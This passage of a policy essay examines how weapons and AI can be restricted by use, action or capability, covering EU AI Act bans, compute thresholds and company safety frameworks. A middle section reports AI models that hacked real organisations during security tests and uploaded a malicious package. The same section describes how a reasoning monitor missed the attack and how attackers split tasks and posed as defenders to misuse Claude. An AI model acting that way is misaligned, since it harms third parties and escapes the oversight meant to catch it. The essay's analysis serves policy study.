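The adopted wording, as Løvold quotes it, requires the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether that law needs further development. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference endorsed the September elements but added no prohibition to them.

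Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The result is a small advance on 2023, because the group will now write an instrument instead of parts of one, but the 2021 text already used the verb "elaborate." The group and the 2028 meeting both need consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a protocol.

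Neither state would have to join a protocol, but both may oppose one because it could still stigmatise the weapons, influence allies and make it harder to argue that existing law is enough. These concerns may also explain why the ban on unpredictable weapons failed, even though few commanders would want a weapon that might attack their own troops. Both states seem to object to new law itself as much as to giving up any particular weapon.

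### Is the blinding laser ban a good precedent?

Campaigners who cite the 1995 laser protocol argue that governments gave up one new weapon early because its effects were abhorrent, and that they can do so again without waiting for a catastrophe. The protocol had 111 members in May 2026.

Crootof considers the protocol on blinding lasers a poor precedent for restricting autonomous weapons. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas autonomy offers speed and numbers that human operators can't match. The protocol also covers one narrow kind of weapon, while autonomy can be part of almost any weapon. And armies already had autonomous weapons when the campaign against them began.

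These objections are strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but weaker against the narrow prohibitions that the Red Cross proposes, which would leave most autonomous weapons legal, much as the protocol left most lasers legal. Armies would probably give up as little under a ban on unpredictable weapons as they did under the laser ban. They would give up much more under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

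Autonomy has substitutes for some purposes. Russia and Ukraine fly drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't block these commands, so the pilot stays in control throughout the flight. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

### What current wars do to the chance of a ban

UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The investigators did not establish that the drones had chosen targets by themselves. Some drones used in Ukraine already lock on to targets their pilots have picked. According to activists cited by ABC News, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread.

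An army that has lock-on drones can make them fully autonomous by changing their software. This makes it much harder to ban autonomous weapons before armies depend on them, as the laser protocol did with blinding lasers, although some AI companies have refused to supply models for that purpose. Watts found that states accept limits on widely deployed weapons more readily than bans, which suggests that the regulatory tier now has better prospects than the prohibitions. Wartime use could also create the revulsion that has helped some earlier bans, but no single attack has yet had that effect.

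Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW, as the states behind the mine and cluster munitions treaties did when they could not reach consensus there. They could also work through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The October vote suggests many states would take part, though voting for a call to negotiate is easier than giving up a weapon.

Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. Japan has argued that rules will be effective only if countries with advanced technology take part, and its neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against even the October resolution. The mine treaty achieved a good deal without the biggest military powers, because its members destroyed their stockpiles. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty may have little to destroy, because a state could comply by deleting software and restore it within a day.

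## Can AI be restricted by what it is used for or what it does?

Lawmakers and companies have more often limited what AI systems may be used for than banned people from possessing them. Some have also limited what the systems may do, which usually requires the system itself to recognise a forbidden act. The EU has some of the most detailed limits on use in force. Much of the evidence on limiting actions comes from 2026, when AI models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests.

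### The uses that the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally prohibited eight practices. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

| Prohibited practice | What narrows it |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | They must seriously distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
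| Exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | The score must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face-recognition databases from the internet or CCTV | The collection must be untargeted |
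| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Exceptions for sorting lawfully acquired data, including in law enforcement |
| Identifying people at a distance in public, in real time, for law enforcement | Three groups of exceptions, with prior approval |

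A ban's scope often depends on a single word. Suppose a police force predicts who will commit crimes by scoring residents on their personalities, then adds one old parking fine to each file. The prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling, much as a 1914 shell containing both shrapnel and gas did not have spreading gas as its "sole object". The European Commission's guidelines say any extra information must be meaningful, which closes the loophole if courts agree.

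The emotion ban has a gap that is harder to close. An employer may not use software to detect anger in the voices of its call-centre staff, but it may use the same software on the customers who call. The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that detects frustration in workers' emails, even though a manager may learn much the same thing from it. Data protection law could still restrict that software.

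The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission leaves the final word to the EU's Court of Justice.

The ban on real-time identification was the most contested. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a version without exceptions, but national governments insisted on several. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

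These are reasonable purposes, but a police force that wants to find a kidnapped child within an hour needs the cameras and software in place beforehand, and the same equipment can identify everyone at a protest. Critics of police sedatives had a similar worry.

None of this applies to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which the Act excludes altogether.

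### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to fine companies for prohibited practices since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act alongside them a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 yet.

Early enforcement of the EU AI Act has focused on the developers of large models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission asked more than 30 companies for information about safety, security and copyright. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In October, Euronews called security incidents at AI developers the first real test of the rules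 (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

Fines may be hard to enforce against companies abroad. Under older law, several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a database of scraped faces, and they have struggled to collect the money.

### Who is liable for a fake nude image

The EU's ban on nudification apps is the best case to examine closely because its text is recent and unusually detailed. Euronews (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on it on 7 May 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the EU's existing law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, could apply to Grok because Grok was built into the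 platform X, but not to a standalone app.

The new ban covers images as well as realistic video and audio. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. The European Union's preamble excludes cartoons, images of unidentifiable people, and partly nude pictures that don't show intimate parts. Much of the anger about Grok concerned photographs that users had edited to show women in bikinis, and the ban would not cover many of those pictures.

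Liability depends on a person's role. The tests of intended purpose and of design and safeguards apply to providers, who put systems on the market. Deployers, who use the systems, are liable only for using them for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so generating a nude image by accident is not a breach.

Suppose a company runs a general photo editor, and a customer uploads a picture of a colleague and asks the editor to remove her clothes. The company could have removed sexual images from the training data, trained the model to refuse such requests, and added a filter that checks each picture before the customer sees it. These safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, though they don't have to be perfect. If customers then discover that asking for "transparent fabric" gets past the filter, the company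 has to fix that.

A company that releases its model for anyone to download can't add a filter to copies that people already have. The ban partly accounts for this, since it depends on whether a user can get the images "without requiring significant technical modification". If someone retrains the model on pornography and publishes the result, that person becomes a provider, and the original developer may well not be in breach. Regulators will have to decide how much retraining counts as significant. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news item *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

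The ban also leaves out many of the people who make the images, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is therefore probably outside the Act, though the pupil may be breaking national criminal law. The ban is aimed mainly at suppliers, so Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on it, was fair to say "we are stopping it at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

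Many of those suppliers are small and hard to reach. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site at the time. More members, 22, appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app next to a politician's portrait or biography. These sites might not supply an AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover them explicitly.

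Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU, but an anonymous operator abroad may ignore it. The fines may not deter small apps much either. Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that small and medium-sized companies face whichever maximum is lower, €35 million or 7% of turnover, so an app with a turnover of €2 million would be fined at most €140,000. The ban will probably change the behaviour of large companies such as xAI, which have money and staff within reach of European regulators, more than that of the small apps it is named after.

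### National laws forbid uses, and campaigners want limits on capabilities

The EU's preference for use limits is typical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 127 prohibitions in laws, bills, guidance and strategies. Of these, 90 restrict a use, 24 restrict a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome, however it comes about.

About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. One reason is that governments could add the prohibitions on uses to existing laws. A legislature can extend the crime of possessing child abuse images to cover AI-generated images, for example, but it has no similar law to extend when it wants to forbid a model that can evade shutdown.

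The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began in September 2025, focuses on the more dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Its workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of human control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign calls for independent experts to evaluate models before release and for an international body to audit and certify compliance. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement it sought.

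In national law, the study found only one prohibition on AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capability. It left out defence and national security law, which may contain other relevant rules. It also left out the United States and China, where developers train most frontier models.

Conversely, eight of the EU's prohibitions, including the one on scraping images of faces, fall outside the campaign's six areas, although the campaign gives mass surveillance as an example of a red line.

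The study's argument for capability limits is that before release, a regulator can test what a model can do, but it can punish a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it. The nudification ban complicates this contrast because it aims to stop a use but requires safeguards for general image models before release.

A ban on a use also needs somebody to notice breaches, and 56% of the prohibitions specify no way to detect them. Most of the others rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself or don't specify who is responsible. By the study's percentages, only about eight of the 127 name an outside monitor. Detection methods are missing most often from the strictest rules, the absolute bans, where 27 of 39 specify none. This is partly because some of them are in criminal statutes, which rarely explain how anyone will discover the crime. Police work and complaints are supposed to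 do that. These methods are adequate when a victim knows what happened, as with a fake nude that circulates at school, but they are much less useful against secret surveillance.

### Limits that companies write

AI companies also set use limits through usage policies, the conditions customers accept to use a model. These typically forbid writing malicious software, developing biological weapons and making sexual images of children, among other things. A company that runs the model on its own computers can look for violations and close accounts, so these rules are easier to enforce than many laws.

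A company can also rewrite its usage policies whenever it likes. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. A policy is even weaker when customers can download the model. Meta's terms forbade military use of its Llama models, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

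A dispute over two such limits became public in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was supplying the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) but wanted to exclude the models' use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", according to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, by the company's chief executive.

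Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, gave the company until that Friday to agree. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that he threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), and President Trump announced that the government would remove the company from all federal systems.

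The Department sent a formal letter in early March. According to The Verge's *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*, Amodei said that Anthropic would go to court and that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. FAI's open letter, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*, argued that the law behind the designation exists to keep out foreign adversaries and that using it against an American company set a dangerous precedent.

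A serious argument for the Department's position is that voters can remove a government that misuses AI but have no control over a company that decides which lawful military operations its product may support. Anthropic replied that it did not want to take part in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

That distinction is clearer for surveillance than for weapons. Whether a drone is fully autonomous can depend on how a unit uses it on a particular day, so a supplier would need to know a good deal about the unit's operations to enforce the exception.

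The two exceptions also rest on different reasons. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current AI is too unreliable, and offered to help make it more reliable, so that limit could end as the technology improves. His objection to surveillance was that the law has fallen behind. An American agency can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. If he is right, "any lawful use" permits something close to mass surveillance.

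A supplier's limit applies only to its own product, so a buyer that dislikes one company's terms can turn to another, which is the simplest form of substitution. Within a day of the breakdown, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Department's classified network, though it said the agreement contained similar principles.

### When the AI system has to recognise the forbidden act

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of information on one computer and ask an AI model to break in from another and find it. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before releasing it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that in several exercises Claude was told in its instructions that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

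Anthropic eventually found four incidents, each with a different Claude model, in which this led to break-ins at real organisations. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, and the instructions did not specify which systems they could attack.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email address, opened an account on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package there. PyPI is the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

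In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the target as a real company, but it mistakenly treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica, and stopped when it later recognised the mistake. In most reruns from similar points, however, that model continued the attack.

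Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated, but withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When researchers added clues that Opus 4.7's attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when they made the surroundings look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding task were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the one with Mythos 5.

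In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

Other tests had similar results. Stan reports that in July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately connected it, so a wrong statement about the connection can't explain that case.

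The rule on tear gas also makes the same act lawful in one setting and forbidden in another. But a police officer or a soldier can normally see whether a war is going on. An AI agent has to work out its setting from text and computer output, and the person giving it instructions may be mistaken or lying.

Training the agent to distrust such instructions also hinders legitimate work. Honest testers need to run realistic exercises, and companies pay security firms to attack the companies' own networks. An agent that always refused would be useless for both, but one that accepts every claim that an attack is simulated or permitted will help any criminal who makes that claim.

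A second program can watch the agent, but it may be misled in the same way. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Filters designed to block hacking would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but the testers had switched the filters off.

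### One rule on computer access, written four ways

"No unauthorised access to computers" sounds like a simple limit on what an agent may do. A drafter could write it in at least four ways:

- By purpose: an agent must not enter a computer in order to steal, spy or cause damage.
- By list: an agent must not guess passwords, exploit software flaws or upload malicious code.
- By design: developers must build agents that can connect only to machines and accounts on an approved list.
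- By context: an agent must not enter a computer without its owner's permission.

The table applies each version to five cases. The fourth is based on the 2026 incidents and the others are invented.

| Case | Purpose | List | Design | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief openly asks an agent to steal a company's customer records | Forbidden | Forbidden if the agent needs a listed method | Blocked, unless the thief controls the approved list | Forbidden |
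| An agent looking for a report logs in with a password that a colleague left in a shared file | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Forbidden |
| A company hires a tester to attack its own server | Allowed | Forbidden | Possible once someone approves the server | Allowed |
| An agent in a test attacks a real company that it has classed as simulated | Allowed | Forbidden, but so is the test | Blocked if the restriction works | Forbidden, but the agent may not recognise it |
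| A thief divides a break-in into harmless-looking requests | Forbidden, but hard to recognise | Most steps allowed | Possible if the thief makes the connection | Most steps allowed |

The purpose test works against openly criminal customers and covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It fails in the second and fourth cases because nobody intends harm. The agent breaks in while trying to finish a report or an exercise. Chemical weapons law rarely has this problem because a chemical attack is rarely a side effect of pursuing a harmless goal.

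A list is easier for software to apply, but it misses new methods, just as the chemical schedules missed Novichok agents before they were added. It also forbids the work of honest security testers. Adding "using someone else's password" would fix the second case but create problems for assistants who manage their employers' accounts with permission.

The great advantage of the design rule is that it doesn't depend on what the agent concludes about its surroundings. Anthropic says the four incidents would not have happened if the test networks had been isolated as planned. But that plan was a design rule, and it failed because of a misunderstanding between two companies. A strict list of approved machines would also make an agent much less useful for ordinary tasks such as comparing prices across the web.

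The context rule comes closest to what people mean by "unauthorised", and criminal law in many countries uses a similar test. Even people find this test hard to apply. A police officer in the US state of Georgia used his own valid password to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the federal law on computer access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his reason was improper. An agent would have to settle similar questions during a task, often without being able to ask the owner.

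Drafters could combine the versions, as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with lists. The context rule could define the offence, the list could specify which actions need a person's approval, and the design rule could limit the damage when the agent misjudges its setting. This combination would handle the first four cases reasonably well.

A theft divided into separate requests would still be hard to restrict. Suppose a thief first asks an agent which software a company uses, which is often public. In a new conversation, he asks for a program that checks whether a login page locks people out after several wrong passwords, a normal security test. In a third, he asks for help sorting a large file of customer records. He runs the program and steals the file himself, so the agent never enters the company's computers. Each request has a common innocent explanation, and someone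 could recognize the theft only by seeing the requests together.

Attackers have already misused an AI system by hiding their purpose from it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless, and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests.

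A developer can look for such patterns across all of one customer's requests, which is how Anthropic was able to investigate that campaign. But a careful thief can spread the requests over several accounts or use models from different companies. Chemical suppliers face a similar problem when a buyer orders each ingredient of a weapon from a different firm, and governments respond by requiring reports and export licences for the most worrying ingredients. AI companies could similarly share information about suspicious customers, but requests for help with passwords and customer files are nearly all innocent and far more common than orders for nerve agent ingredients.

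## Can AI be restricted by what it is able to do?

A model that can't write a working break-in program is no use to a thief who wants one, even if he splits the job into several requests. Unlike limits on uses and actions, a capability limit doesn't require anyone to judge what a customer intends, or the model to work out where it is being used. But somebody has to establish what the model can do, and people often want the same ability for good reasons.

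### Why a capability is harder to define than a weapon

An engineer can take a landmine apart to see how it works, but nobody can yet tell what an AI model is able to do by examining the billions of numbers it consists of. Developers instead infer its abilities from tests, and the results depend on the tools, time and instructions that testers give the model. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The same model can fail a test one month and pass it the next because somebody wrote better instructions.

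A model's failure on a test therefore shows only that the testers didn't get it to succeed. The problem may be getting worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post for the testing organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Models may also learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

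An AI model can gain capabilities that its developers did not seek, whereas landmines are made deliberately. A company that wants a better programming assistant trains it on code and rewards it for making programs work. The model also learns how programs break, which is much of what a hacker needs to know. After testing Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported advances in both programming and cybersecurity.

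Attackers and defenders both need to find software flaws. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 100-character name and never checks the length. A longer name can overwrite the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the name carefully may be able to take over the machine. A defender has to find the same flaw to add the missing check. A rule that stopped models from finding such flaws would leave them in place for human attackers and for anyone using a model that didn't follow the rule.

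Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology than in programming. A developer could leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training material and keep most of the model's usefulness, though vaccine researchers would lose some help. But a developer couldn't leave out programming and still sell a programming assistant.

### The lines that developers have drawn

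Several AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the protections each requires. The table lists three thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has no threshold for cyberattacks, and one from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Capability | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
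| Known types of chemical or biological weapon (Anthropic) | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for finding ways round the filters, protection against theft |
| New chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back such work | The same protections for more kinds of request, and advice to governments on detecting the threat |
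| Cyberattacks (OpenAI's "Critical" level) | Without human help, the model can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Automated AI research (Anthropic) | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, research into much stronger security, published risk reports with outside review |

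As an example of the second threshold, Anthropic's policy describes a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs using the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a lower level, called High. Under the framework, the company doesn't release a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of doing so.

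None of these thresholds forbids a capability. They are closer to the quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which determine when a plant must accept inspections, than to the treaty's ban. Anthropic does promise to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. But the promise applies only while the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

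### Two developers reach a threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had a Critical cyber capability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

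The threshold was only part of OpenAI's reason for slowing development. The company also cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. By November the public could use a version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so reaching the threshold did not prevent its release.

The Hugging Face break-in had already started an argument about where the Critical threshold was. OpenAI had rated its newest model at the time, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. The article also included the view that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI has a reasonable defence, because the definition refers to "many" hardened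 systems and one successful attack doesn't prove that a model can break into that many. But the company has not specified how many it means.

In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models". A document dated one day earlier said that Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

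Counting expected progress gives earlier warning, but outsiders have trouble checking a company's expectations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had extensive access to confidential data, but its readers could not see most of the evidence it had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organisations had this evidence and were still uncertain how to interpret it.

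### Most of the thresholds are qualitative

Words such as "significantly", "many" and "dramatic" leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, complain that regulators have to work with "qualitative descriptions" and competing approaches. A nuclear engineer can list the ways a reactor's pumps and valves might fail and estimate the chance of each, but Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. The EU's code of practice for large models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

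*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly criticizes the term "superhuman research-scientist". Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and the essay finds no criterion for when this amounts to superhuman research in general. It also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, but none tested it for self-improvement.

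Putting a number on a limit doesn't always make it easier to apply. Anthropic's policy defines doubled progress as two years' worth in a single year. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. But to judge whether progress has doubled, the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without help from AI, which nobody can observe.

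The wording of this threshold has already caused confusion. Until April 2026, readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In February, Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

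Broad wording at least covers methods nobody has thought of yet, as the general purpose criterion does. Chemical inspectors can combine that criterion with quantities they can weigh, and the closest AI has to such a quantity is training compute.

### Training compute as a proxy

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Their strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

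These laws use compute to decide which developers they cover, and they require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for the rules in all three places. So although the laws set a precise compute cutoff, the companies mostly write the thresholds in the frameworks themselves.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty, would ban training AI models above a compute limit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything above 10²⁴ would be illegal.

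The upper limit is strict enough to stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025 and which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models like these. The draft sets the limit low on the grounds that a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

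A poorly chosen threshold matters more in the treaty than in the laws, because the treaty's ban fails if a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Under California's law, the developer of a capable model that falls below the threshold avoids some reporting.

### How quickly the number loses its meaning

Tonnage limits on warships also used a proxy, but tonnage was a more stable one. The same amount of training compute achieves several times more each year because researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The draft treaty uses an older estimate of threefold. The table applies both rates to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now.

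| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold a year | FLOP needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At the sixfold rate, the computing power needed to train a model with this capability falls below the EU's threshold in about 15 months and below the draft treaty's ban in about two and a half years. Both rates are averages of past progress, and neither includes the gains from letting a trained model use more computing power on each answer, which is another way around the thresholds.

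A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already excludes some of the models it was meant to cover. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that these included models that had advanced the frontier. He added that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

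Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies rarely ask for rules that burden them more than their rivals. But with progress at sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of it.

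Limits could also be based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Loss measures the result of training rather than the effort, so developers can't get a model under a loss limit just by using a more efficient algorithm. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

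Kaplan's disclosure also started a debate about treaties. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10²⁶. The reply is fair, because a model trained just below 10²⁶ would fall under California's threshold but still be almost a hundred times over the limit in the draft treaty. The disclosure is a serious problem for the existing state laws and could later become one for a treaty.

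### Restricting research as well as training

The draft treaty would counter erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Besides capping training, it would forbid algorithmic research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

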